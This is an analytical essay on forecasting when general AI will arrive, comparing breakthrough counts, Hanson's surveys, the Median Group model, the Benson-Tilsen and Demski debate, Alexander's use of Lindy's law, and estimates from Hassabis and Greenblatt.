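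Wright's method spread slowly, even though he published it in an ordinary journal, lived to 98 and defended it throughout his career. The statistician Henry Niles attacked it in 1922, arguing that causation was just perfect correlation. Animal breeders adopted Wright's diagrams. In 1928 Wright's father, the economist Philip Wright, published a related way of separating supply from demand, but economists overlooked it and had to reinvent it in the 1940s. Sociologists took up path diagrams in large numbers only after Otis Dudley Duncan explained them in 1966, 45 years after the main paper. Pearl later gave them a general mathematical basis.

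According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov's axioms became dominant in research and advanced teaching only after the Second World War, although the standard legend is that they transformed probability at once. Mark Kac remembered being frightened off by the abstractness of Kolmogorov's book as a student in Lwów. Paul Lévy, one of the leading probabilists in France, never used the framework in his own research.

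Cifarelli and Regazzini report that de Finetti credited Savage with turning his views from a "blasphemous but harmless heresy" into one that statisticians had to deal with. This happened about 20 years after de Finetti had worked out those views. Savage did much the same for Ramsey. Solomonoff waited less time for recognition. Gács and Vitányi say his work attracted little attention until 1968, when Kolmogorov, who had reached similar conclusions independently, began to cite it.

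These delays affect the count because people list an advance only after they recognise it. A forecaster who compiled the list in 1950 would have included Kolmogorov, and probably von Neumann and Morgenstern. Wright, Ramsey and de Finetti, three of the five entries from 1921 to 1944, would probably have been missing, so the rate for that period would have looked less than half as fast as it does now. The apparent quiet since 1995 may be partly due to the same delay in recognition.

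## The view that many insights remain and arrive slowly

Some people think progress is slow, even allowing for delays in recognizing breakthroughs, and that many insights are still missing. They expect general AI to take many more decades, or even centuries. Robin Hanson reached this view by asking how far each field of AI had come, rather than by listing breakthroughs.

### Hanson's estimate

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. When he presented a paper on probability at the field's main conference in 1991, someone asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. Specialists in probability had founded their own conference to have somewhere to publish. When Hanson spoke at that conference in 2012, mathematical theory had become standard in AI. He used the occasion to judge what two decades of work had achieved.

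Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that over the previous twenty years AI had moved 5–10% of the way from its starting abilities to human level, at least in the areas related to probability, which he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration, and thought one could even say that progress had slowed over thirty years, because Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. He concluded that, at current rates, AI would probably take at least a century to reach human level, and maybe a great many centuries. He also doubted that a perfect balance between theory and applications would have more than doubled the rate of progress.

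The demonstration that impressed Hanson most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences true and thought only 8% described something important in the video. Hanson considered this good work on a very hard problem.

His forecast divides the years elapsed by the fraction of the distance to human ability covered in that time. If AI covers 5% in 20 years, the total is 400 years and 380 remain. If it covers 10%, the total is 200 years and 180 remain. The two forecasts are 200 years apart, yet few people could say with any confidence whether their field has come 5% or 10% of the way.

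The estimated rate also depends on the period chosen. Hanson's twenty-year period began around 1992, just after the publication of the book he considered the big advance. A thirty-year period would have included the book and probably given a faster rate.

Hanson asked a few others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years, and they roughly agreed with him. He kept asking people at talks, workshops and private events until 2017. *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists the answers. Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human ability, Murray Shanahan put knowledge representation at 10%, and Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%. Aaron Dollar thought robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way. Boi Faltings, however, said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as drawing up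 a timetable, had passed human ability before the twenty years began.

Hanson wanted people to judge their field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight they might pick out the areas where AI had done well. This precaution was sensible, but it could also hide kinds of progress that nobody had planned for.

Nine of the roughly fifteen people said whether progress was speeding up. Three thought it was steady, two thought it was slowing and four thought it was accelerating. Three of those four answered in 2015 or 2016 and placed the acceleration within the previous five years or less. Neural networks became the dominant method in much of AI during those years. A neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in the autumn of 2012, weeks after Hanson published his estimate.

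So Hanson took his measurement just before the pace changed. Cardie's 20% figure implied that language processing would reach human level in the 2090s, which now looks far too late for most language tasks. Current models routinely describe short videos. Hanson could reply that general AI also needs progress in nearly every other subfield. In a 2016 book, he estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer. Fast progress in language doesn't refute that estimate, but it counts against assuming a steady rate.

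### A larger survey with a much shorter answer

AI Impacts also ran a larger survey in 2016, asking machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human ability the subfield had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares the results with Hanson's. The calculation assumes that progress continues at its average past rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human ability.

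| Whose answers | Median wait from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, about 15 people | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all 107 usable answers | 36 years | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield (69 people) | 24 years | 2044 |
| At least 10 years (38 people) | 86 years | 2106 |
| At least 20 years (8 people) | 142 years | 2162 |
| Answers about machine learning as a whole | 32 years | 2052 |
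| Answers about a narrower subfield | 44 years | 2064 |

The figure of 372 years is less precise than it looks. A single answer of 5% given in 2012 produces exactly that number, which is 400 years less the 20 already gone and the 8 between 2012 and 2020. An answer of 10% in the same year would give 172 years.

Hanson suggested that his figure was longer because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field. Experience does seem to explain part of the gap, though only eight people in the larger survey had that much experience. AI Impacts suggests that, if most progress is recent, newcomers would report faster progress because they missed the slow years that veterans include in their averages. It adds that newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen.

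Newcomers may also appear more optimistic than veterans because people asked for a fraction like this tend to pick a round number, perhaps much the same one whatever the period. An answer of 10% implies that 45 years remain if the person has spent five years in the field, and 180 if they have spent twenty. Even if everyone gave the same answer, these newcomers would appear four times as optimistic as the veterans.

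Other details suggest that respondents didn't think very hard about their fractions. Machine learning as a whole should reach human level no sooner than its typical part, but their answers imply that it would do so 12 years earlier. However, when respondents to the same survey directly estimated the year by which human-level AI was as likely as not, their median answer was also 2056. Other wordings of the question gave less consistent results.

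Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating, so even the shorter figures may be too long. But the survey covered only machine learning. Hanson had also asked about analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the larger survey named. If general AI needs ideas from fields like those, or from a field that doesn't exist yet, the 36-year figure leaves out the slowest part of the work.

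### The objection from computing power

A more serious problem with Hanson's version is that researchers had far more computing power at the end of his twenty years than at the start. The price of computing had been falling about tenfold every 7.7 years, so the same money bought roughly 400 times as much by the end. Extending the line for another 372 years at "current rates" therefore assumes that computing power keeps growing at that pace.

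Critics of the forecast have calculated what this would imply by 2392. Over those 372 years, computing would become about 10^48 times cheaper, and spending on the largest AI system would rise about 360,000-fold if it grew with the world economy, at 3.5% a year. GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took around 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. A model trained in 2392 would use more than 10^76.

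This is far more than evolution seems to have needed. Epoch AI's review describes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, that estimates the computation needed to build general AI by comparing it with natural processes. The top of Cotra's range, for repeating the work of evolution, is about 10^52 operations. Since evolution produced human intelligence, it is hard to believe that engineers would need a trillion trillion times more. Energy would also be a limit, because all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could power only about 10^55 basic steps on a conventional computer, even one as efficient as thermodynamics allows.

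The critics conclude that the percentages must rise faster as resources grow, so most of the apparent progress comes near the end. A dollar that grows by 10% a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars, but only 24 more to become ten billion. Someone extrapolating in a straight line from the first billion would expect the other nine billion to take nearly two thousand years.

Something similar may have happened in nature. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, and more than 99% of the history of life had passed before chimpanzees appeared. Yet few experts would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's mind was 99% of the way to human ability.

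The objection works only if computing power can substitute for ideas. Someone who thinks nobody would know how to build general AI even with an unlimited computer can accept all these numbers and still expect a long wait. Hanson can't easily give this reply. He has suggested that faster hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms, because researchers have plenty of decent ideas that they can't test until computers improve.

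Hanson has also measured the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy, so his estimate of centuries depends on how fast the economy grows. At one doubling every 15 years, twenty doublings take three centuries. If the economy came to double every month, as he thinks it might once people can run copies of human brains on computers, all twenty would take less than two years.

The objection is also much weaker against the 142-year figure from the eight veterans. The same calculation gives about 10^43 operations, which is within Cotra's range for evolution. The objection therefore rules out Hanson's longest forecasts but not a wait of about a century.

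### The Median Group's model

A count of insights avoids some of this trouble, because an insight, by definition, lets people do more with the same resources. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, listed the major technical insights behind AI and built the model that Epoch AI later reviewed. *More Insight Timelines*, a short forum post that praises the list, mentions that it goes back to China's Han dynasty, about two thousand years ago. This is presumably because a Chinese textbook of that period explains how to solve simultaneous equations by much the same method that programs use today.

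The post suggests making similar lists for other subjects and judging how important each insight was. The Median Group's forecast could use such weights, because it counts a discovery that only just matches the LSTM in importance the same as one that changed the whole field.

The model forecasts an 8% chance by 2050 but a median after the year 3000 because it uses a Pareto distribution. A rough reconstruction shows how this happens, using illustrative parameters rather than the Median Group's own.

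Suppose the present stock of insights accumulated at a constant rate over the 73 years from 1945, where the model's straight line begins, to 2018. At that rate, doubling the stock would take another 73 years, the next doubling 146, and the one after that 292. Under a Pareto distribution, each doubling has the same chance of being enough, given that the earlier ones were not. With an exponent of 0.23, that chance is about 15%, so it would take more than four doublings, or about 1,400 years, for the total chance to reach 50%.

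This gives about 3% by 2030, 8% by 2050, 10% by 2060 and 16% by 2100, close to the figures Epoch AI reports. Other combinations fit about as well, such as 50 years of past progress and an exponent of 0.19.

The exponent reflects how many insights the forecaster thinks general AI needs in total, relative to the number people already have. An exponent of 0.23 implies a 59% chance that it needs more than ten times the present stock, and a 35% chance that it needs more than a hundred times. These probabilities seem very hard to defend, because a hundred times everything found in computer science since the 1940s is a great deal left to discover, and nothing in the history of AI suggests that particular scale.

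The table shows what happens under other assumptions, still counting from 2018.

| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.23 | 3% | 8% | 16% | about 3430 |
| Exponent 0.23, but at most ten times the present stock | 8% | 20% | 39% | about 2140 |
| Exponent 0.5 | 7% | 17% | 31% | about 2240 |
| Exponent 1 (Lindy's law) | 14% | 30% | 53% | about 2090 |

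Ruling out the most extreme guesses about the total number of insights brings the median forward by almost 1,300 years, even though the dates of past discoveries stay the same. The forecast depends much more on the forecaster's guess about that total than on the historical rate of discovery.

The eight Epoch AI staff who rated the model gave it an average weight of 3%. Two gave it none, and the highest weight was 15%. Half their total weight went to Cotra's model, which gives a 47% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050.

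The staff can't have objected to the Median Group's model only because of its low numbers, since they rated two other models with similar forecasts more favorably. One treats the years of AI research since 1956 as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds. It gives 11% by 2050 and received 28% of the weight. The other, which builds on work by Hanson, looks at how often the world economy has moved to a much faster mode of growth. It gives 8% by 2050 and received 16% of the weight.

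The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it may seem. They use different histories, but all three allow for waits of centuries when little is known about the true rate. Epoch AI suggests that the long tails in such models probably correspond to futures in which general AI requires several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. Cotra's model extrapolates inputs that are already understood, such as computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. The choice between the three models and Cotra's therefore depends on whether general AI requires such unforeseen breakthroughs.

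### Ideas that must come in order

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on logical induction with Garrabrant, thinks many of the insights needed for general AI are still missing. He set out this view in 2023, basing it on how people find deep ideas. By general AI he meant something that can transform the world as humanity has, by learning how to work things out and then using what it learns to reshape matter on a large scale. This is a more demanding standard than doing most people's jobs.

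He expects people to build the first such system by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence. His examples of existing ideas include probability distributions, search, universal computation and gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors. He thought, though not very strongly, that some necessary ideas were still missing.

In his view, these ideas arrive slowly because many depend on earlier ones and because very few people, whom he describes as great natural philosophers, have them. AI companies were increasing their computing power far faster than in most of the field's history, but the number of such thinkers was growing much more slowly. Many of the new researchers were enlarging or varying existing systems, and they often had similar ideas. Even many original thinkers could do little to speed up a sequence in which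 each step depends on the one before.

Benson-Tilsen gave a 3–10% chance of general AI within the next 10 to 15 years, and 40–45% over the 45 years after that. His median was around 2075. He allowed for a very long wait, in case general AI is extremely hard or civilisation collapses first. He admitted that he had almost no idea how much more understanding was needed, and that the numbers were little better than guesses.

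For a proper model, he suggested a mixture of Erlang distributions. The forecaster would calculate the wait for each possible number of missing ideas and average the results, weighted by how likely each number is. The forecaster would then stretch or compress the time scale to account for changes in how many people do original research.

His guesses are close to what the historical record might suggest. The breakthroughs on the strict list since 1933 came an average of 18 years apart. As an illustration, suppose that two, three or four more are missing, with equal probability, and that they arrive one after another at that rate. The chance of having them all is then about 4% within 10 years and 9% within 15, and the median wait is 47 years, or until 2070 counting from 2023. The chance within 58 years is 62%, a little higher than his 43–55%.

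He did not derive his forecast this way, and small changes to the assumptions would break the match. Still, someone can expect a wait of about half a century without believing that hundreds of insights are missing, because three ideas as large as Pearl's or Kolmogorov's would be enough to explain it.

He also answers the argument from evolution. He agrees that people with enough computing power could eventually run an artificial evolution that produces general AI, but he expects the first attempts to produce almost nothing. Life might never start, or might stop developing soon after it did. Researchers could shorten the process, but the shortcuts might remove whatever made natural evolution so productive, and finding good ones would itself take conceptual progress.

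He is equally doubtful of claims that AI needs just one more thing, such as memory or continual learning. One of his examples is self-play, in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself. AlphaZero became extremely strong at chess and Go this way. Children also learn by playing, and animals evolved in competition with their own kind, but both processes are much richer than a board game against a copy. Having one useful version of an idea doesn't mean that engineers have, or will soon have, its most powerful version.

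Forecasters who count breakthroughs by crossing problems off a list can underestimate how much work remains. A paper might introduce a method that can fairly be called continual learning, and a forecaster might then reduce the number of missing breakthroughs by one. If the method works only in a narrow setting, most of the original problem is still unsolved.

### The exchange with Demski

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated these arguments with Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who thought superintelligence was more likely than not by about 2030. By superintelligence Demski meant AI that can do almost anything better than people. Their written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, shows where the two views differ.

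Benson-Tilsen claimed that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which computers don't contain by default. He saw no strong evidence that people had found most of these ideas, so he thought forecasters should spread the probability of its arrival over a long period.

Demski accepted that some ideas were necessary but expected them to be much easier to find. He also thought the comparison with bridges proved little, because a pile of steel is unlikely to become a bridge by accident but far more likely to become one if engineers are trying to build it. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but replied that predicting a bridge within a few years still requires some knowledge of what the first one would take, and ideally a working demonstration of its main parts.

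Demski thought language models came close to being such a demonstration, since he could talk to a computer much as he would to a person. Benson-Tilsen argued that because people had assumed fluent conversation required general intelligence, they took a machine's fluency as evidence that it was generally intelligent. But they should also have taken it as evidence that conversation requires less intelligence than they had thought. He attributed much of the recent improvement to training on human writing, which companies had already largely used up.

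They also disagreed about what the history of ideas shows. Demski suggested that AI could take over the routine parts of research and leave people more time for creative work. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He wrote that the necessary ideas are ones "you usually get 0 of in your life, 1 if you're lucky", and that only a genius of historic importance has several. He said he based this on the history of ideas, but he didn't list examples.

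Demski asked why that should be the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the rate. Some fields advance through rare, large insights and others through frequent small ones. A programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by fixing one thing after another. Demski guessed that even a rocket engineer might improve an engine several times in a career without being a genius. He expected progress to be easier where people have put in little effort so far, where related technologies keep improving, and where researchers can quickly test whether an idea works. He thought that language models still had plenty of room for improvement and that ideas for making AI more capable were fairly easy to test, though he didn't expect better hardware alone to produce superintelligence within a decade. He also asked why Benson-Tilsen excluded AI's recent record.

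Demski described two big changes of method in the recent part of that record. The first was to train language models on people's judgements of their answers, which led to ChatGPT in 2022. The second was to train them to reason at length on problems whose answers a computer can check, which led to the reasoning models of 2024. These dates suggest one such change about every two years.

The two rates produce very different forecasts. If three changes like these are missing and one arrives every two years, the constant-rate model gives a 46% chance that all three arrive within five years. If the missing pieces are three breakthroughs that arrive once every 18 years, the chance falls to 0.3%. Demski and Benson-Tilsen could agree on the formula and on the number of missing pieces and still expect very different timelines, because they disagree about how large those pieces are.

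Benson-Tilsen responded to the recent record by arguing that each set of ideas eventually runs out. If carriages had gone from one horse to two, four and then eight, an observer might predict that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but only because engineers invented new kinds of engine. He expected AI to keep improving in the same way, through new ideas that nobody could take for granted. The history is plausible, but it doesn't show that the next ideas have to be rare. Engines improved fairly steadily for two centuries because engineers kept finding new ideas.

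Another participant had compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Whenever someone named a weakness of language models, Demski could suggest a fix, but other weaknesses would keep appearing. Demski answered that researchers trying to make AI more capable can try as many fixes as they like, since a failed experiment wastes only time and money. He also thought they might not have to fix every weakness themselves, because AI that was good enough at research could take over the work.

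He argued that even an uncreative AI might speed up progress, because ideas in AI have often waited years for someone to implement them. A professor's plan might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to carry out. If AI could do the programming in a few weeks, researchers could try every neglected idea in the literature and combine the ones that work. On this view, many of the necessary ideas may already exist in old papers, and the slow supply of great thinkers that Benson-Tilsen describes would matter less than how fast people can test those ideas.

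By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate for superintelligence by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. He reasoned that at one change of method every two years, people would make only one or two more before 2030, unless AI sped up the work. Either those changes would have to be enough to produce AI that could make major innovations, or companies would have to get there by building larger models before the money ran out, which he expected around 2028. Benson-Tilsen's estimate was around 1% or below. The illustration with two to four missing breakthroughs gives 1.2% for its first five years.

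Some of the evidence Demski discussed is now out of date. He reported that language models explained textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes when he asked for something new, and tended to assume the conclusion when trying to prove new theorems. He thought better training might fix this, and on mathematics he was right. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

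Benson-Tilsen had anticipated such results and set a different test. He predicted that in the next few years language models probably would not invent many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science unaided, or match then-current models using 1/300 of the training data. When someone later asked whether AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind, he said they had changed it very little and were hard to evaluate. He thought proving something new was a much broader category than inventing a concept that others want to use.

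He did say that he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians regularly took new concepts from the reasoning of language models and built further theory on them. He added that even this might be easier than it sounds, and so be weaker evidence of general intelligence than he currently thought. That worry is reasonable, but it makes his view harder to test. The question about Erdős's problems came before AI proved the much more famous theorems of late 2026, and mathematicians now have far more machine-made work to search for such concepts.

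## The view that few breakthroughs remain and could come soon

Someone can agree with Benson-Tilsen that general AI needs new ideas and still expect it within a decade if they think that only one or two are missing and that big enough ideas appear every few years, like the changes of method Demski described.

### Berg's three questions

In *Question 5*, part of the series *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research*, Cameron Berg (2022) asks how long safety researchers have to finish their work. He thinks that directly estimating the number of years until general AI is the wrong way to find out, so he asks three smaller questions: how many major breakthroughs remain before general AI; whether each one, on average, brings the next closer, delays it or makes no difference; and how long the first will take.

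Berg counts a breakthrough as major if it changes the basic approach of machine learning. His candidates from the past are deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), the transformer (the network design behind LLMs), and Q-learning (learning from rewards which action is best in each situation).

Berg's example is a forecaster called Bob, who thinks two breakthroughs are missing, the first is less than three years away, and each wait will be shorter than the last. Two breakthroughs make three waits, because after the second one people still have to build general AI. If each wait is shorter than the one before by a small amount ε, the total is at most

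3 + (3 − ε) + (3 − 2ε) = 9 − 3ε

or just under nine years. Berg puts Bob's average estimate at about six.

The nine-year limit holds only if Bob is certain that each wait will last at most three years. If three years is instead his average for each wait, the constant-rate model gives a 42% chance that the three waits together take more than nine years.

Berg says his second question matters most, and he compares the possible answers to games. A sudoku gets easier as the squares fill up. In chess, the opening moves are often automatic and the hard thinking comes later. In a sports match, scoring takes about as long at the end as at the start. He thinks AI could turn out like any of these. But a sudoku player can see how many squares are empty, while nobody in AI research can see how many breakthroughs remain.

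The method also doesn't provide Bob's figure of three years. He has to get that from another source, most obviously the history of AI.

### Alexander's use of Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) responds to the argument that LLMs can't become general AI, so a new paradigm is necessary, and general AI is therefore too far off to worry about. He accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument and asks how new it would have to be.

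He treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree. His landmarks since the 1950s are the multi-layer perceptron (a network of artificial neurons stacked in layers, 1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), and the two changes Demski described, which produced chatbots (2022) and reasoning models (2024). On this tree, today's chatbots all share a recent ancestor, and if general AI needs a new paradigm, it will branch off from some earlier point.

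Sceptics disagree about where that point is. Alexander reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first general AI may use deep learning but not LLMs, in which case the missing advance would be about as big as the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of LLMs, expects general AI to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as big as deep learning itself.

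Alexander then applies Lindy's law, which gives a 25% chance that a wait will end within a third of the time already elapsed and a 50% chance that it will end within the same time again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the law gives a 25% chance of an equally big breakthrough within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning was 16 years old, so a breakthrough of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years and a 50% chance within 16.

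Someone who thinks general AI needs one more advance of either size should therefore allow a 25% chance that it comes within three to five years. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs to be enough predict general AI in about the same time.

This refutes the argument he set out to answer, that general AI must be far off because it needs a new idea. It gives less support to a short timeline, because the same calculation leaves a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81.

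### Which landmark starts the clock

Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that the law's estimate depends on when you ask. In 2007, forty years after the multi-layer perceptron, the law would have given a median of forty more years, but deep learning arrived in three. In 2011 it would have given a median of one year, but the transformer took six. Someone who asked five minutes after the release of an early language model would have expected the next paradigm in another five minutes.

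The first two cases count against the law less than they seem to, because it gives a wide range around each median. In 2007 it would have given a 7% chance of an advance within three years, and in 2011 a 14% chance of waiting more than six years. The last case doesn't meet the law's assumption that the forecaster has no special reason to ask at that moment, because someone reacting to a product launch has one.

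A better objection is that forecasters know more than one date, so they don't need a rule designed for people who know almost nothing. One commenter averaged the gaps between Alexander's landmarks from 1967 to 2024 and got 14 years. Another thought that only the 43-year gap before deep learning shows how long an advance of that size takes. The second commenter also suspected that brains are efficient because they are analogue. If so, the new paradigm would have to branch off from a point before digital computers, and the law would put its median arrival about 80 years away.

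Alexander replied that he was trying to find the average time between such breakthroughs, but would give more weight to recent ones because the pace may have changed. The table shows how much these choices matter. The rows based on gaps between breakthroughs are illustrative and assume a constant rate.

| How the forecaster sets the rate | 25% chance within | Even odds within |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law from reasoning models (2024) | 8 months | 2 years |
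| Average of the three gaps since 2010 | 1.3 years | 3 years |
| Lindy's law from the transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years |
| Average of all four gaps since 1967 | 4 years | 10 years |
| Lindy's law from deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years |
| The single gap from 1967 to 2010 | 12 years | 30 years |
| Lindy's law from digital computers (1940s) | 27 years | 80 years |

Alexander's figures for the transformer are close to those from averaging all four gaps, so using Lindy's law instead of a constant rate makes little difference here. The estimate depends much more on the size of the missing advance. If general AI needs only a step as big as reasoning models, that step could come very soon. If general AI needs something comparable to deep learning, the estimate depends on either a single gap or a single date.

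People also dispute the choice of landmarks. Several commenters were surprised that the list leaves out backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection in a network. It became widely known in 1986, and including it would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years. Others denied that the transformer was a new paradigm, because it combined techniques that researchers had already published, such as attention and residual connections.

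### One advance or several

Lindy's law, used this way, predicts when some advance as big as the transformer will arrive, but general AI may need a particular one. For example, if LLMs fall short because they can't keep learning after training, a new way to generate video might be as big an advance as the transformer without solving that problem. If one in three advances of that size would supply the missing piece, the time needed for a 25% chance of getting it rises from three years to nine, and the median rises from nine years to 27.

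Alexander's answer is that researchers won't search at random. He expects companies to avoid new paradigms as long as larger LLMs keep improving. If that stops, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes where it left off. He thinks a new paradigm is most likely to start wherever LLMs stop working.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten said this assumed an invisible hand that delivers a new idea whenever the old one runs out, and asked why it had taken 43 years to deliver deep learning. Alexander pointed to an argument by the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, which he had summarised in an earlier post. Another commenter described the argument's main claim as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear", and found little evidence for it in that post. This commenter added that people could have adopted backpropagation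 at least a decade earlier, apparently without more computing power.

Alexander's answer is fairly convincing for ideas that people have proposed but not tested on a large scale. It doesn't help with ideas that nobody has had yet.

A lack of funding for alternatives to LLMs could also slow the search. One reader argued that LLMs absorb almost all the funding, so a rival approach would first have to prove itself in universities. Alexander agreed that academia was the more likely source, but noted that investors often fund strange ideas. Another reader named four well-known researchers who had each raised more than a billion dollars for their own companies. According to this reader, three of them were betting on systems that learn much more from experience and depend less on human knowledge: LeCun, Ilya Sutskever (a co-founder of OpenAI) and David Silver (who led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's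 Go program). Other readers were unsure what some of these companies were making.

The argument weakens much more if several advances must come one after another. One commenter said that the need for new paradigms could easily delay AI for a long time if you suppose that 20 to 100 of them are missing, and suspected that Hanson still thinks something like this. Even two or three make a large difference. The next table extends Alexander's calculation to several advances, assuming the same unknown rate for each.

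| Advances needed in sequence | Transformer-sized: 25% chance within | Even odds within | Deep-learning-sized: 25% chance within | Even odds within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 9 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 22 years | 16 years | 39 years |
| 3 | 15 years | 35 years | 27 years | 62 years |

The chance of making all the needed advances within three years is 25% if one transformer-sized advance is needed, about 6% if two are needed, and under 2% if three are needed. Someone who thinks three are missing would have a median estimate in the early 2060s, not very far from Benson-Tilsen's.

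### Harder ideas and slow development

Alexander considers two other reasons why general AI might take longer than his calculation suggests. One is that researchers may have already found the easy ideas. He replies that fields usually gain researchers as they age, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He expects the next advance in AI to arrive sooner than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI itself will soon contribute. Whether extra researchers make up for harder problems is a large question, and the short timeline depends on it more than his brief reply suggests.

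The other reason is that a new idea can take years to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building larger systems, which they wouldn't have to do again. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, a leading company could quickly provide enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain with it.

Two comments on Astral Codex Ten make this less certain. One points out that OpenAI's researchers had to run many experiments in those five years, often in sequence, and estimates that the work would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's computers. The other notes that companies have designed their newest hardware for the kind of calculation transformers do, so a different paradigm might run badly on it.

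Two years of development would move the points at which Alexander's probabilities reach 25% from three and five years to about five and seven, which is still soon. Berg's method already includes this delay, since Bob's third wait comes after the last breakthrough.

### What Hassabis says is missing

In a December 2025 interview, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis estimated that general AI needs "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" in addition to scaling, and put it five to ten years away. TeamDay summarises the interview in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*.

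He has also named the abilities he thinks are missing. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him saying that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Hassabis also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can consider at one time. By April 2026, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gave his list as continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. Because he names four problems but only one or two missing breakthroughs, he presumably expects one idea to solve several of them.

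Hassabis sets a high standard for general AI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), he proposes a test in which an AI that knows only what people knew by 1901 has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

Even so, Hassabis has quickly moved his forecast earlier. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected general AI within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in the profile, which Mint republished as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

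Hassabis's new date is hard to reconcile with his earlier count of one or two missing breakthroughs. On Alexander's list, the transformer came seven years after deep learning. If breakthroughs of that size come every seven years on average, the chance of at least one within three years is 35%, and the chance of at least two is 7%. If Hassabis still thinks one or two are missing, he must expect them to come much faster than before, or believe that researchers have already done much of the work. Someone in his position may well know of unpublished results that justify this. He has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously, which is a reason to treat his exact dates with caution.

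Other researchers who think LLMs are insufficient tend to describe the kind of advance they want without saying how many such advances are needed. One commenter under Alexander's post, who doesn't expect LLMs to scale to superintelligence, gave a range of 5 to 25 years, possibly less or more. That range covers most of the calculations above and is probably about as precise as the evidence allows.

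### One breakthrough per decade

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt predicted slower progress. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had predicted that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt interpreted this as including AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, and he gave that about a 6% chance of happening by early 2027.

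His main reason was that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was growing fast, but nowhere near fast enough, so the prediction probably required a breakthrough that would push progress well above the trend. He estimated that, at least in automating software engineering, "massive (trend-breaking) breakthroughs" come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years".

Under the constant-rate model, a rate of one such breakthrough per decade gives about a 14% chance of one in the year and a half between November 2025 and spring 2027. A rate of one every two years gives 53%. Greenblatt's 6% is consistent with the slower rate if somewhat under half of such breakthroughs would be enough. He didn't calculate it this way, and he gives no list of past breakthroughs to support the rate.

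Greenblatt's rate counts only advances big enough to make AI progress visibly faster than the trend. He says the trend already includes some substantial advances, so his figure is narrower than the rate of major conceptual breakthroughs, though people sometimes treat the two as the same. His low rate is compatible with his fairly short timeline: he thought AI at least as capable as Anthropic described was more likely than not within ten years, because ordinary progress might produce it without any trend-breaking breakthrough.

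If general AI does need breakthroughs this large and one is missing, the rate implies a 63% chance of getting it within ten years. If two are missing, the chance of getting both in that time falls to 26%, and the average wait for both is 20 years.

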